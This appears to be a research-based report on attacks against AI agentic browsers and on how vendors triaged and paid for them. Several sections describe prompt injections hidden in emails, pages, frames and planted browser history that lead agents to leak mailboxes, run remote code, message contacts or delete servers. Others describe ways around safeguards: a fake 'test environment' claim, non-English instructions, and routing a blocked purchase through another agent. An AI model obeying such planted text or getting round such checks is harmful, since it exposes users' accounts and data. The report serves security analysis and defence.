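The auditors found Comet's main weakness before it had any public users. They showed that a web page could impersonate the user or the developers and take data from Gmail. If Perplexity did close those gaps before launch, its fixes were probably too narrow. Brave's Reddit comment again used a summary to reach Gmail, and Zenity's invitation again contained fake system instructions. Zenity's redirect to the user's files also works much like the auditors' redirect to Gmail.

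Other findings went beyond what the auditors demonstrated. All five of their exploits started with a summary of a web page and targeted Gmail, so blocking them would not necessarily protect against instructions in a link or a screenshot, or keep the agent out of local files and a password vault. Trail of Bits' advice to limit the agent's permissions would have covered more of these cases. Perplexity restricted the agent's access to local files in January 2026, nine months after the audit's tests, but left users to restrict access to their password vaults.

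## Two paid reports on the code that links the agent to the browser

Perplexity acted much faster on a flaw that didn't depend on fooling a model. On 19 August 2025, the day before Brave published its attack on Comet, the security company Hacktron reported that one click on a link could give an attacker control of Comet's agent. Perplexity released a fix within a day and paid Hacktron $6,000. Two months later, Hacktron found a similar flaw in OpenAI's Atlas and earned $5,000. Both flaws were in the code that carries commands from the vendor's website to the browser.

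### Websites that can command the browser

The model behind an agent usually runs on the vendor's servers, and in Comet and Atlas the vendor's website helps direct it. To open a tab or read a page for the user, that website has to send commands to the browser, which ordinary websites can't do. So the vendor creates a private channel to the browser and a list of the sites that may use it.

Perplexity and OpenAI both allowed too many sites to send commands to the browser. Comet accepted them from every subdomain of perplexity.ai, and Atlas accepted them from every subdomain of chatgpt.com and openai.com. A large company's subdomains often include forums, event pages and other sites unrelated to the agent. The same-origin policy stops a script on a forum from reading the chat page, but both companies gave the forum the same power over the browser as the chat page.

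This design can make a small flaw very serious. XSS on a forum would normally expose little more than the victim's forum account. If the forum is on the list, the attacker's script can also use the agent's commands, and the browser accepts them because they come from the vendor's site. Training the model to resist hidden instructions doesn't help, because the attack doesn't depend on the model following them.

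### Comet: from a logout page to Gmail

Most of Comet's assistant runs in a built-in extension. Hacktron's *Securing Perplexity’s AI Browser from a One-Click UXSS* (2025) describes how the researchers read the extension's settings, noticed that it trusted every Perplexity subdomain, and began searching those subdomains for XSS. They found it on the logout page of a fellowship site. A link to that page could specify where to send the user after logging out, and the page accepted code in place of a web address. A firewall blocked their first attempts, but one researcher found a way past it.

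The script could then use several of the extension's commands. One, apparently meant for testing, returned the full contents of any page, including files on the user's computer. Others belonged to the agent's normal tools, and in its demonstration Hacktron used them to open Gmail in a tab and read messages. A third kind started the agent on a task the attacker chose. The extension passed the task to Perplexity's servers, which sent back the clicks and other actions to perform. Hacktron also demonstrated changing the victim's Perplexity username.

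Only the last of these involved a model. The attacker didn't have to disguise the instructions because they arrived through a channel meant for legitimate requests, as in Koi's attack on Claude's extension.

Hacktron calls the flaw a universal XSS, which is a slightly loose use of the term. A classic universal XSS runs the attacker's own code inside other sites, while Hacktron describes reading and operating those sites through the extension. The consequences for the victim would be much the same.

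Hacktron also tried to get from the browser to running programs on the computer. It tried to use the browser's privileged internal pages and to install a malicious extension with extensive permissions, but neither attempt worked.

### Atlas: login codes in a list of tabs

Atlas was very new when Hacktron examined it. On the day Hacktron filed its report, Fortune (2025) described users' first attempts to attack the browser.

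OpenAI had connected its websites to Atlas through Mojo, the system that Chromium's processes use to exchange messages. Normally, only a browser's internal pages, such as settings and downloads, have direct access to Mojo. Hacktron found that Atlas also gave this access to OpenAI's sites.

The researchers again needed XSS on one of those sites, and this time it was harder to find. They found that a page on OpenAI's forum accepted messages from other browser windows and used an address in those messages without sanitising it. The page did this only for logged-in visitors, but a second flaw let an attacker's page log the victim in to the forum. The login link expired quickly, so Hacktron generated new ones automatically.

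A script on the forum page could open and close tabs, search the browsing history, change preferences and list the address of every open tab. An attacker could break into accounts using only the tab list, because many sites put a temporary code in the address during login. When someone logs in to a site with a GitHub account, for example, GitHub sends the browser back to that site with the code in the address, and the site exchanges the code for access to the account. An attacker's script could start this process in a new tab, request the tab list repeatedly, and copy the code when it appeared.

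Hacktron demonstrated this with the connection between ChatGPT and GitHub, and used the stolen code to access the victim's GitHub repositories. Hacktron says the method also works with Facebook, Reddit and many other services. It did not try to take over a ChatGPT account, which has a more complicated login process.

Several attempts to go further failed:

- **A bookmark containing code:** this might have let the attacker run code inside another site, but Atlas refused to save it, and the script had no way to click it.
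- **Code in place of a web address:** the researchers hoped that Atlas would run it inside the page already open in a tab, but it didn't.
- **A link to a program on the computer:** Atlas hands some links to macOS, which might have launched the program, but it opens links to local files in a tab instead.
- **Commands to the agent:** after filing the report, the researchers tried to make the agent send them the victim's email, as they had with Comet, and could not.

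Atlas therefore limited the damage better than Comet did. An attacker could track the victim's browsing and steal login codes, but Hacktron did not find a general way to read the pages' contents. Hacktron says the flaw may not have been exactly as bad as universal XSS but was "somewhere in that territory".

### Why both vendors could act within a day

| | Comet | Atlas |
|---|---|---|
| Reported | 19 August 2025, by email | 23 October 2025, through Bugcrowd |
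| Fixed | 20 August | 23 October |
| Reward | $6,000, date not given | $5,000, on 28 October |
| Published | 24 November | 2 December |

A triager could check these reports in the traditional way. The script requests the list of tabs and the browser returns it, so the test should give the same result each time. Google requires a high-quality Chrome report to be reliably reproducible and to include a minimal test case, and these reports would have had no trouble meeting those requirements. The 50% rule in OpenAI's later safety bounty would not have been an obstacle either.

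In each case, a web page failed to sanitise an address, and the browser trusted too many sites. Correcting either mistake would have blocked the attack without retraining a model. Hacktron confirmed Perplexity's fix on 21 August. That clean result is stronger evidence than Brave's, because attackers can reword a prompt injection to get around a fix.

Conventional flaws don't always get this treatment. Another researcher reported a way to steal the permissions that macOS had granted to Atlas, and OpenAI decided not to patch it, according to wts.dev's *How I "hacked" ChatGPT Atlas... and why it wasn't patched*. Such an attack generally needs hostile software already on the computer, which may have made it seem less urgent. Hacktron probably helped its case by waiting to file its Atlas report until it could demonstrate serious harm to a user, though a researcher who waits risks someone else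 reporting the flaw first.

A quick patch can also leave the underlying design unchanged. Hacktron doesn't say exactly what either vendor changed. OpenAI released a new version of Atlas, so it presumably did more than repair the forum page. Perplexity seems to have kept its broad list. In November 2025, SquareX found that Comet's built-in extensions could still communicate with perplexity.ai subdomains, according to Help Net Security's *Security gap in Perplexity’s Comet browser exposed users to system-level attacks*. SquareX warned that XSS on one of those subdomains could let an attacker run commands on the computer, which Hacktron had failed to do.

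SecurityWeek notes that SquareX demonstrated its attack with a fake extension rather than an XSS flaw. But Hacktron had found such a flaw on a Perplexity site three months earlier, so an attack through XSS was more realistic than the demonstration made it look.

Anthropic's response to Koi is a better model. Its extension now trusts only one exact address, so XSS on another subdomain no longer gives an attacker the agent's powers. Vendors could reduce the risk further by removing commands that only their own testers need.

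### What Chrome paid for comparable flaws

Under its March 2025 rules, Google paid up to $30,000 for a high-impact universal XSS flaw or site isolation bypass. The maximum was $20,000 for moderate impact and $10,000 for a basic report or a low-impact flaw. Arghire had already reported the $30,000 maximum in SecurityWeek in August 2024.

Google did pay that much for a similar flaw in the time between Hacktron's two reports. CVE-2025-10201 was also in Mojo, and INCIBE's *CVE-2025-10201* (2025) says it let a specially built web page bypass site isolation in Chrome on Android, Linux and ChromeOS. According to Security Affairs' *Google fixes critical Chrome flaw, researcher earns $43K*, Google paid the two researchers who reported it $30,000, five times the Comet reward and six times the Atlas one. Perplexity's $6,000 reward for the Comet flaw was closer to Chrome's rewards in 2012. Chromium Blog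 (2012) listed a base reward of $2,000 for a well-reported universal XSS and said a new bonus was expected to raise it to $4,000.

Some of the difference is reasonable, because Chrome has far more users than Comet or Atlas had, and a flaw in the code it shares with other Chromium browsers can affect their users too. Google also might not have paid Hacktron the maximum for both flaws. The Comet flaw would have been a strong candidate for it, since it exposed any site after one click. The Atlas flaw mainly exposed addresses, so Google could have classed it as a leak of user information, for which it paid up to $25,000, $10,000 or $2,000 depending on impact. OpenAI's $5,000 would fall within the middle level.

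It is also unclear which of Google's programmes would have assessed a comparable attack. Google sends flaws in its websites to its general bounty and flaws in the browser to Chrome's, but Hacktron's attacks needed both kinds. A panel that looked only at the forum page could easily have treated the Atlas report as routine XSS.

The $5,000 reward looks low for an Atlas flaw that could expose accounts on many services, and OpenAI's rules allowed a larger one. eWeek's *OpenAI Increases Bug Bounty Payout to $100,000 Max* (2025) reports that OpenAI had raised its maximum fivefold in March 2025, although $5,000 was near the top of the range it listed for ordinary flaws. Hacktron mentions an earlier attack on this type of login, a Facebook account takeover that earned its finder $44,625.

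### What Hacktron gained besides the rewards

Hacktron sells AI tools that search code for security flaws, and it used both posts to promote them. The timelines and amounts above come from Hacktron's own accounts, and it had an interest in making the flaws sound serious.

Although the posts partly serve as advertisements, Hacktron reports the attacks that failed and credits its researchers with finding the XSS in both cases. In Comet, a researcher came across it before the company's tool finished searching, and in Atlas, the tool didn't find anything quickly. Hacktron also calls the idea that an AI hacker can secure a company's code by itself "a marketing lie".

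In July 2026, Hacktron's researchers used a malicious profile picture to take over the server behind OpenAI's community forum, according to Tom's Hardware's *Hackers breach OpenAI using Claude tools, gaining access to employee accounts*. They then used a flaw in the shared login system to get into employees' ChatGPT and Codex accounts, and from there into OpenAI's private code. As with Atlas, a forum had access to much more than it needed. OpenAI reportedly fixed the problem within 14 hours and paid $6,500, only $1,500 more than for the Atlas flaw.

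On 6 November 2026, OpenAI announced that it would work with Hacktron to test its connections to outside services (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Teams With Hacktron to Test Connections to Third-Party Services*, 2026). In *Partnering with OpenAI*, Hacktron's chief executive, Zhang, says the collaboration follows Hacktron's work in the bounty programme. A security firm can afford to accept a modest reward if the report may bring in customers. Independent researchers with nothing to sell have more reason to work on Chrome, where the same kind of flaw can earn several times as much.

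## Findings reported to several browser vendors at once

Hacktron reported a different flaw to each company, so its two rewards don't show how Perplexity and OpenAI would judge the same evidence. Testing many products at once allows a better comparison. In early 2026, Roesner and Kohlbrenner sent findings from one set of tests to seven vendors, and the responses ranged from detailed discussion to silence. Zenity reported attacks on five products and also got mixed responses. The main disagreement is over whether an agent's ability to carry data between websites is itself a flaw, or becomes one only when somebody demonstrates a complete attack.

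### Seven browsers and a page about Alice

Roesner and Kohlbrenner assumed that some prompt injections will always succeed and examined what the software around the model would then allow. To test what each agent could read, they built web pages with facts about a fictional Alice. On one page, they wrote that Alice likes cats, and in an embedded frame from a different site, they wrote that she likes horses. They then asked the agent which animals Alice likes. If the answer included horses, the agent had read the frame, which the same-origin policy would have stopped a script on the outer page from doing.

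They also asked each agent to type into a form. In a final test, the page contained instructions to fill in two boxes, and the user told the agent to do whatever the page said. If an agent failed a test, they repeated it at least three times in new chats.

| Product | Reads frames from other sites | Reads tabs from other sites | Reads hidden passwords | Types when the user asks | Types when the page asks |
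|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas, agent mode | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Atlas, ordinary mode | no | through chat memory | no | with permission | with permission |
| Chrome with Gemini | yes | with permission | no | yes | no |
| Claude for Chrome | yes | with permission | yes | yes | no |
| Comet | yes | no | no | yes, except passwords | no |
| Edge with Copilot | no | yes | no | no | no |
| Brave Leo | no | with permission | no | no | no |
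| Firefox AI Mode | no | no | no | no | no |

Atlas, Chrome, Claude and Comet could each read another site's frame and type on the page. A hostile page that hijacked one of them could therefore collect private data and send it out. Edge could read other tabs without asking but would not type anything. Chrome's result fits Google's decision to ship a simpler version of its origin limits first, since the full design would stop the agent from reading frames that belong to unlisted sites.

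The good results for Brave and Edge may not apply to their agents. Roesner and Kohlbrenner tested stable versions in late January and early February. Brave's AI browsing was then available only in Nightly, so they tested the Leo assistant without it. Edge's assistant responded that it could not interact with pages, but by August Zenity had used Edge's agent to damage a database.

The table also records only what the agents did. A "no" may mean the software prevented the action or that the model refused and might agree to a better-worded request.

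### The attack on Atlas

Roesner and Kohlbrenner demonstrated data theft only on Atlas in agent mode. The attacker's page contained a frame from another site, a form, and instructions to include the frame's contents in any summary and enter that summary in the form. When the user asked for a summary, the agent read both sites and typed the summary into the form, which automatically submitted it to the attacker's server.

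This version of the attack has become harder to use against real sites because many sites that hold private data refuse to load inside another site's frame, and cookie restrictions can leave the framed page logged out. But the attack also worked in the opposite direction, with a hostile frame stealing from the page around it. An attacker might only have to buy advertising space to place such a frame. The University of Washington compares this to an ad on an email site that takes information from the user's messages.

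A hijacked agent could also submit a form on another site, such as one that changes an account setting. Roesner and Kohlbrenner consider this especially dangerous with Claude because its extension can run code on any page. In their demonstration, instructions in a frame led Claude to alter the surrounding page. Claude first asked the user to confirm, so this was not a complete attack.

### Was OpenAI right to want a complete attack?

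All seven vendors had more than 60 days' notice before publication. In their paper, Roesner and Kohlbrenner report thoughtful replies from Brave, Google and Microsoft, and no reply from Anthropic, Perplexity or Mozilla. OpenAI declined the report because it did not include an end-to-end prompt injection attack.

The University of Washington later wrote that Perplexity had also declined the report. On their project page, Roesner and Kohlbrenner attribute the objection about the missing attack to OpenAI and Firefox, but they also list Firefox among the vendors that had not replied. They probably meant Perplexity instead of Firefox when they attributed the objection, which would mean OpenAI and Perplexity gave the same reason.

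OpenAI had some grounds for its objection. Roesner and Kohlbrenner call their injection "simplified", and they did not try to develop a sophisticated one. A real attacker has to get past the model's training while the user is asking for something ordinary. If vendors accepted every report that assumed a successful injection, they would receive many descriptions of the same weakness. OpenAI received the report before its safety bounty opened, when its rules still treated most problems with model behaviour as unsuitable for a bounty.

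However, Nolan (2025) reported in Fortune that OpenAI expects some attack methods against AI browsers to persist. If some injections will always get through, users depend on whatever limits still apply afterwards, and a researcher can test those limits without a polished injection. Google takes this view of its own agent, saying that a hijacked agent with unrestricted access is comparable to a site isolation bypass.

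The vendors' responses also don't match the strength of the evidence. Google discussed the findings although the researchers had no working injection for Chrome, while OpenAI declined them for the one product on which the researchers had shown data leaving a frame. Traditional bounties often pay something for partial proof, as Chrome's did under its March 2025 rules for a basic report of a site isolation bypass.

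OpenAI could reasonably have refused to pay the full reward for this report. It had much less reason to reject the report entirely, because the finding concerns the browser's design and would still be true after any particular injection stopped working.

### How often complete attacks succeed

In June 2026, Wang and colleagues published stronger evidence with SOPBench, their benchmark for leaks between websites. In each test with an attacker, the user first asks the agent to do something with private information on one site, such as a bank. The user then gives it an ordinary task on a second site, where the attacker has planted instructions to reveal that information. The benchmark combines ten kinds of private site with five sites where the agent could leak the data: X, Discord, GitHub, Reddit and Google Forms. Wang and colleagues count a leak only if the agent writes exactly the information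 the attacker wanted.

The researchers ran each of the 50 combinations three times on Atlas, using instructions written by hand. Their results add up to 99 leaks in 150 runs, or 66%. Comet's rate was between 61% and 67%, depending on which of three models it used. Atlas leaked in 29 of 30 runs with Google Forms, where the attacker controls the whole page, and in 58% of the other runs, where the attacker can only post content.

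These attacks began with ordinary requests and ran to completion, which largely answers the objection that nobody had shown a complete attack. The average for Atlas is above the 50% that OpenAI's safety bounty now requires. However, that rule applies to each attack separately, and three runs are too few to establish a rate. The tests also used imitation websites and exploited what the agent remembered from the previous site, while the earlier attack on Atlas used a frame.

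An attacker who could automate the process would succeed more often. The open-source browser BrowserOS, running GPT-5.4, leaked data to Reddit in 3% to 42% of runs when the attack instructions were handwritten, depending on the kind of private site. After an automated attacker improved the instructions, it did so in 31% to 73% of runs.

Even without an attacker, BrowserOS leaked the contents of a framed private page in every run, with all three models, when the user asked for a summary in a text box. The agent leaked nothing when it visited the two sites one after the other and neither contained hostile text, so this result is specific to frames. The problem would be easy to reproduce, but the vendor might reject a report of it because no attacker is involved. Rejecting it would be a mistake, because a hostile site could create the same conditions by embedding another site and waiting for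 someone to request a summary.

### Tracking where the agent's text came from

SOPGuard, the origin-labelling defence that Wang and colleagues built, also has to label what the agent writes itself, which is the difficult part. If a summary *d′* draws on several pages, it needs the origins of all of them:

o(d′) = ⋃ o(w_j), for every page *j* in *J*

Here *J* is the set of pages that contributed to the summary. Suppose the agent has read a bank page, a shop and a forum, and then writes a forum reply based only on the forum. Assigning all three origins to the reply would trigger a needless warning, so SOPGuard asks the model which pages the reply came from. A user who wants to send order details from a shop to a friend on Discord can approve the transfer when SOPGuard asks.

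SOPGuard stopped all the leaks on the benchmark. It made tasks take 2% to 6% longer but did not measurably reduce how many the agent completed. With the two better models, its labels closely matched those people assigned, scoring at least 0.955, where 1 is a perfect match.

The labelling still depends on a model's judgment, so a hostile page could try to make the model mislabel a text's source. Users may also approve a warning without reading it, as Brave argued about per-site prompts. Roesner and Kohlbrenner cite earlier research that supports this concern.

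Looking for hostile text was much less effective. Wang and colleagues tested five detectors, and none had low rates of both missed attacks and false alarms. BrowseSafe, from Perplexity's research, missed 41% to 64% of the contaminated pages, depending on the site, and wrongly flagged 7% to 39% of the clean ones. The newer detector from the same line of research did far better on its developers' own test pages, but it still needs to be tested in a similar way on pages chosen by someone else.

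### False memories

An agent can also carry information from one site to another long after the user has closed the page. Trail of Bits treats an agent's conversation history and stored state as a separate trust zone, alongside the websites, the servers that run the model and the wider internet. It uses these zones to find where data can cross between them without adequate controls.

Near the end of their experiments, Roesner and Kohlbrenner asked Comet about all the animals Alice likes. It named seven, combining information from pages and chats on different sites. Atlas and Chrome with Gemini also drew on past chats. If one of the pages had been hostile, its false information would have been in the same list, a problem called memory poisoning. For example, a user might visit a fake bank site that gives a false telephone number. The agent may recognise the site as fraudulent at the time,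 but later recall the number without its source and give it to the user who wants to call the bank.

This attack doesn't need a prompt injection, because the page can state something false, but planted instructions can make it worse. According to a summary by the UW Security and Privacy Research Lab, a July 2026 preprint co-written by Roesner found that attacks that plant hostile text in an agent's memory files could succeed in later sessions as well as the current one.

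Zenity demonstrated a similar method with browser history. A single click lets the attacker use a 16-year-old browser feature to add invented entries to the history, and the agent later treats these entries as facts about the user. Zenity reports that this led Gemini to delete live servers in a user's Amazon cloud account, Edge to leak the user's browsing history, and Atlas to add the attacker to a private GitHub repository. The entries stay until the user clears the history.

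Attacks that plant an entry in an agent's memory are awkward to report because they span more than one session. Chromium asks for a recording that starts in a fresh session, but the researcher has to record both the earlier session and the later one. The vendor has to decide whether the flaw lies in the page that planted the entry, the memory that stored it, or the agent that relied on it.

### A message that spreads and a purchase by proxy

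Zenity presented this work at the Black Hat security conference in August 2026. Gulf News' *Browser AI flaws let hidden prompts blast spam to all your WhatsApp* reports more than 20 security issues in products from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and Perplexity. They include the attacks on Comet through calendar invitations.

In the main demonstration, a user asks Atlas to sign up for a newsletter from a post on X. A planted comment leads the agent to a page with hidden instructions, which send it to the user's open WhatsApp Web session. The agent then messages every contact and asks them to sign up for the newsletter. The message would spread further only if a contact gave that job to a vulnerable agent, rather than signing up by hand or ignoring the message.

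The researchers combined several tricks to get the attack past OpenAI's safeguards. They blended it into the task the user requested, a technique they call "intent collision". They also told the agent that it was in a test environment where the WhatsApp users weren't real. According to Gulf News, the filters were built to catch threats in English, so the researchers presumably wrote the instructions in another language.

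In another experiment, Atlas put a tablet in the user's Amazon basket and entered the attacker's delivery address. OpenAI's safeguards stopped it from completing the purchase. The researchers then had Atlas ask Rufus, Amazon's own shopping assistant, to place the order, and Rufus did so without any manipulation. A better safeguard would check whether an action leads to a charge on the user's card, whichever agent places the order.

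It is unclear which company should fix this vulnerability. Rufus received a request from a logged-in customer's account and had no obvious sign that the customer hadn't written it. Zenity says it reported the attack to OpenAI but doesn't mention reporting it to Amazon.

OpenAI received Zenity's report in January 2026 and acknowledged it. In August, the company told reporters that prompt injection was an active area of research, that it had strengthened Atlas's protections earlier in the year, and that the same protections now covered browsing in the ChatGPT app. But SecurityWeek's *Zero-Click AI Browser Hacking* describes the findings as still unpatched. Both could be true, because better training can make an attack fail more often while still letting the agent move between the same sites. Atlas was about to close, so it matters more whether Zenity's attacks work on its replacements.

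Zenity's researchers still considered Atlas the best protected of the products they tested. Zenity Labs' *Grand Theft Atlas* contrasts it with agents that can reach a user's files or localhost, the address for programs running on the user's own computer. Chrome and Edge tried to keep their agents away from localhost, but Zenity got around both limits. Comet had no such limit. The researchers used Comet to gain full control of a computer through locally installed AI software. They did the same with Chrome through a Jupyter notebook, a tool that runs code, and used Edge to corrupt a database.

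The Chrome and Edge attacks should be easier to judge than the WhatsApp message, because Zenity crossed a limit that each vendor had set. Zenity says it reported the attacks, but the vendors' decisions are unconfirmed.

### Why Anthropic called a mailbox theft "informative"

Zenity's attack on Claude starts with an email containing invisible instructions. When the user asks for a summary of recent messages, Claude follows the instructions and uses its tool for running code on web pages. Claude should refuse to run an openly malicious script, so the attacker hides the harmful code in a software package on a server they control. Claude then runs a short command that appears only to load a harmless package.

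The code runs inside the user's logged-in session. Zenity used it to copy the user's Gmail inbox and share their entire Google Drive. The researchers also took over Slack and X accounts by starting a login or password reset and having the agent read the verification code from Gmail. Zenity says the attack worked even in the mode where Claude is supposed to ask before acting.

Anthropic received the findings in December 2025 and January 2026 and classified them as "informative", according to SecurityWeek. Bounty platforms generally use that label for reports that are useful but don't need an immediate fix. During the same weeks, Anthropic promptly fixed the flaw that Koi had reported, a mistake in the extension's own code that also exposed Gmail and Google Drive. Zenity's attack instead depended on Claude treating an email's contents as true.

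The difference makes sense if Anthropic's triagers ask whether the code did something its developers didn't intend, but it makes much less sense to a user whose mailbox has been copied. Anthropic also had a specific change it could make, such as restricting which outside packages the code tool could load. Roesner and Kohlbrenner had separately identified Claude's ability to run code on any site as the most dangerous capability they found.

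Zenity's own description of the problem may have made it easier for vendors to reject its reports. *PleaseFix*, a conference abstract by Zenity co-founder Bargury (2026), calls the underlying problems "design choices, not vulnerabilities". Bargury is criticising the vendors for giving agents too much power, but a triager could quote the same words when closing a report, because bounties pay for vulnerabilities. CTech's *Israeli researchers uncover zero-click attacks targeting AI browsers* reports that some of the five vendors issued fixes, while others argued that the behaviour was intended.

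Perplexity's rule against Comet's agent opening local files shows that a vendor can address a design choice, even if the first version has gaps. Anthropic could likewise have the extension enforce the rule "Claude should not run hostile code", and then pay researchers who break it.

### Who did the research and what vendors decided

Zenity sells products for securing AI agents and announced $125 million in new funding the same week as its Black Hat talk. It had a clear interest in presenting agentic browsers as dangerous and beyond the vendors' ability to fix. The university researchers had no product to sell, though Microsoft partly funded Roesner and Kohlbrenner's work, and Edge was among the safer browsers in their results. Their test pages and prompts are public, so others can check them. Both groups reached similar conclusions about Claude and Atlas, which makes Zenity's commercial interest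 a weaker reason to doubt those findings.

Security companies published three other such findings: HashJack, from Cato Networks, in November 2025, and two from LayerX, BioShocking in June 2026 and BragJack in September 2026. The vendors' decisions on all three are unconfirmed.

The last three rows of the table are single-vendor reports, included for contrast. They concern flaws in the code around the model, and only Hacktron's reports are known to have earned a reward.

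| Finding | Vendor | Decision | Fix | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent access across sites (Roesner and Kohlbrenner) | OpenAI | declined | none reported | none reported |
| Same | Perplexity | declined, by the later account | none reported | none reported |
| Same | Brave, Google, Microsoft | discussed; outcome unknown | none reported | none reported |
| Same | Anthropic, Mozilla | no reply | none reported | none reported |
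| Leaks in SOPBench (Wang and colleagues) | OpenAI, Perplexity | unknown | unknown | unknown |
| WhatsApp messages and Amazon purchase (Zenity) | OpenAI | acknowledged | general improvements; attacks reportedly unpatched in August 2026 | none reported |
| Code run through Claude (Zenity) | Anthropic | "informative" | reportedly unpatched in August 2026 | none reported |
| Local files through Comet (Zenity) | Perplexity | accepted, highest priority | blocked, then bypassed; status of last bypass unknown | none reported |
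| Programs on the user's computer (Zenity) | Google, Microsoft, Perplexity | unknown | unknown | none reported |
| Planted browser history (Zenity) | Google, Microsoft, OpenAI | unknown | unknown | none reported |
| HashJack (Cato Networks) | unconfirmed | unconfirmed | unconfirmed | unconfirmed |
| BioShocking and BragJack (LayerX) | unconfirmed | unconfirmed | unconfirmed | unconfirmed |
| Commands to Claude's extension (Koi) | Anthropic | accepted | fixed in 20 days | none reported |
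| Commands to Comet (Hacktron) | Perplexity | accepted | fixed within a day | $6,000 |
| Commands to Atlas (Hacktron) | OpenAI | accepted | fixed the same day | $5,000 |

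## AI-written reports and the 2026 changes to browser bounties

Hacktron used its own AI tools to search for flaws, and by early 2026 many other people were doing the same with general-purpose models. By March, Chrome had received more bug reports than in all of 2025, according to Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026). The older kinds of report began to pile up just as vendors were asking for a new and awkward kind, about AI agents. Google had added the agent to Chrome's bounty only three months earlier, and OpenAI opened its safety bounty in March.

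### What the extra reports contain

Google now receives 15 times as many duplicate reports as in 2023, and the average report is three times as long. Google's *Expanding Transparency* explains that researchers use AI agents both to find flaws and to write them up. The figures come from an announcement about the Google & Alphabet VRP, the company's general bounty, so they may not hold for Chrome. They also don't show that most reports are worthless, because a duplicate can describe a real flaw that somebody else reported first. This is likely to happen more often when many people use similar models to search the same code.

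Even a bad report takes time to reject. Help Net Security's *AI takes on a bigger role in finding Chrome vulnerabilities* (2026) quotes Google as saying that triaging one report, mostly by hand, used to take 5 to 30 minutes or more. At that rate, a thousand reports would take about 83 to 500 hours or more. Google is now moving to automated triage that combines fixed rules with AI.

Mozilla had a more encouraging experience. In early 2026, Anthropic used Claude to look for bugs in Firefox and submitted 112 reports in two weeks. Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* reports that Mozilla issued 22 CVEs for them, 14 for high-severity flaws. The other 90 or so were crashes, logic errors and similar bugs that didn't threaten security. Although Mozilla had asked for more reports after confirming the first one, it still had to bring in several engineering teams and treat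 the work much like an incident. This was also about the best case, since Anthropic checked its findings and worked with Mozilla, and a stranger hoping for a quick reward has less reason to be careful.

Opera has received more low-quality AI-written reports, but says the share of reports it accepts has also risen. It doesn't publish the numbers, and it acknowledges that widening the bounty's scope during the same period probably contributed to the rise. Opera's security team sees few of the worst reports because Bugcrowd's staff check them first. Opera is keeping its bounty, but it doesn't mention its Neon agent in its account, so it is unclear whether any accepted reports concerned hijacking.

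### Mozilla's stricter rules

In March 2026, Mozilla made a simple, reproducible test case a condition of any Firefox reward. Reports without credible evidence of a security problem now get much lower priority. Mozilla also reserves seven days for its own automated tools to find a flaw, because some researchers had been rushing to report bugs before those tools found them. Mozilla expects the longer window to affect more reports than the previous one did.

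Mozilla now pays its highest reward only for attacks that take control of Firefox's parent process, which runs outside the sandbox. An attack that only reads memory or moves from one sandboxed process to another no longer counts as a full sandbox escape.

These rules work well for memory-safety bugs, the traditional core of browser bounties. These are coding errors that let a program read or write memory it should not. A triager can open the test case in a special build of Firefox that detects memory errors. The rules are harder to apply to a page that hijacks an agent in three runs out of ten. Mozilla may not have seen many such cases yet, since Firefox's AI Mode neither read across sites nor typed anything in Roesner and Kohlbrenner's tests.

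### Google cuts Chrome's rewards

Google made four main changes in 2026, but they apply to different programmes:

| Date | Programme | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 30 April | Chrome and Android VRPs | lower rewards for many Chrome flaws, higher maximums for Android |
| 1 October | Open Source Software VRP | no new reports of product vulnerabilities |
| 13 October | Chrome VRP | some rewards raised again |
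| 1 December | Google & Alphabet VRP | automatic publication of new reports that earn $10,000 or more |

In April, Google lowered the base reward for a memory-safety bug in Chrome to $500. SecurityWeek's *Google Adjusts Bug Bounties* says the amount rises if the report shows that attackers can easily reach and exploit the bug. Under the March 2025 rules, a basic report could earn up to $7,000 for a bug in the renderer, the sandboxed process that handles web pages, and up to $25,000 for one outside the sandbox. Comparing those maximums with the new $500 base overstates the drop, but researchers still found that some rewards had fallen to a tenth of their previous size.

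Google also now prefers a short report with a working demonstration, because AI can write long explanations with almost no effort and Google's own tools can explain bugs and propose fixes. Its 2025 rules had encouraged researchers to explain a bug's cause and suggest a patch. Google ended its bonuses for showing that a bug lets an attacker run code in the renderer. According to OKDIARIO's *Hasta 20.000 dólares por un solo error* (2026), Google argued that AI had made such demonstrations almost routine.

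The cuts make more sense as a response to Google's own progress in finding and fixing bugs than as an attempt to keep AI out of the programme. A report is worth less to Google if its own tools would have found the bug a few days later. Chrome 149 and 150 together fixed 1,072 security bugs, more than the previous 23 stable releases combined. In May alone, Google's automated checks on new code stopped more than 20 vulnerabilities from reaching users, according to Security Affairs' *Google AI Supercharges Chrome Security, Fixing 1,072 Bugs*. Google also supports researchers who use AI. *Q1 2026 Summary from Chrome Security* (Bawa, 2026) mentions a file that Google publishes for researchers to give their AI agents, so that the agents find more relevant bugs.

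Chrome's release notes give a rough idea of how the cuts affected individual researchers. Google paid $25,000 for a critical "use-after-free" bug reported on 27 March (Google, 2026) and $2,500 for another reported on 8 August (Google, *Stable Channel Update for Desktop*, 2026). In this type of bug, a program uses memory it has already released. The two bugs were in different graphics components, and one researcher may have proved much more than the other, so the new rules may not explain the whole difference.

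Security Affairs' *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Programs* reports Google's announcement that it expected to pay more in total bounties in 2026, even though individual rewards might fall. Google hasn't yet published its spending for the year, so outsiders can't check this.

### The freeze and the partial reversal

On 1 October, Google stopped accepting new product vulnerabilities through its Open Source Software VRP, which covers projects such as the programming language Go and the web framework Angular. In a statement, Google blamed a rise in automated submissions, "the vast majority of which are not valid" (quoted in Help Net Security, *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*, 2026). Google had complained in March about AI-generated reports of imaginary bugs (Keverenge, *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports*, 2026).

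The freeze covers only part of Google's open-source bounty programme. Tom's Hardware's *Google freezes open-source bug bounty program* (2026) notes that researchers can still report supply-chain flaws, meaning weaknesses in how Google builds and distributes the software. Some product flaws may also qualify for Google's cloud bounty. Chrome is also built on an open-source project, but its separate bounty programme stayed open. Google has promised an update on the frozen part in the first quarter of 2027.

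Twelve days later, Google raised Chrome's base reward for memory-safety bugs from $500 to $2,000. Help Net Security's *Google quadruples Chrome bug bounty base pay* gives these amounts:

| Flaw in Chrome | Reward since 13 October |
|---|---|
| Controlled memory write, demonstrated from web content, in the browser, network or GPU (graphics) process | up to $20,000 |
| Other writes, use-after-free bugs or controlled reads in those processes | up to $10,000 |
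| Other reads and crashes in those processes | up to $4,000 |
| Write or use-after-free in the renderer | up to $8,000 |
| Flaw in the sandbox around V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine | $5,000 |
| Logic bug in V8 | $4,000 |
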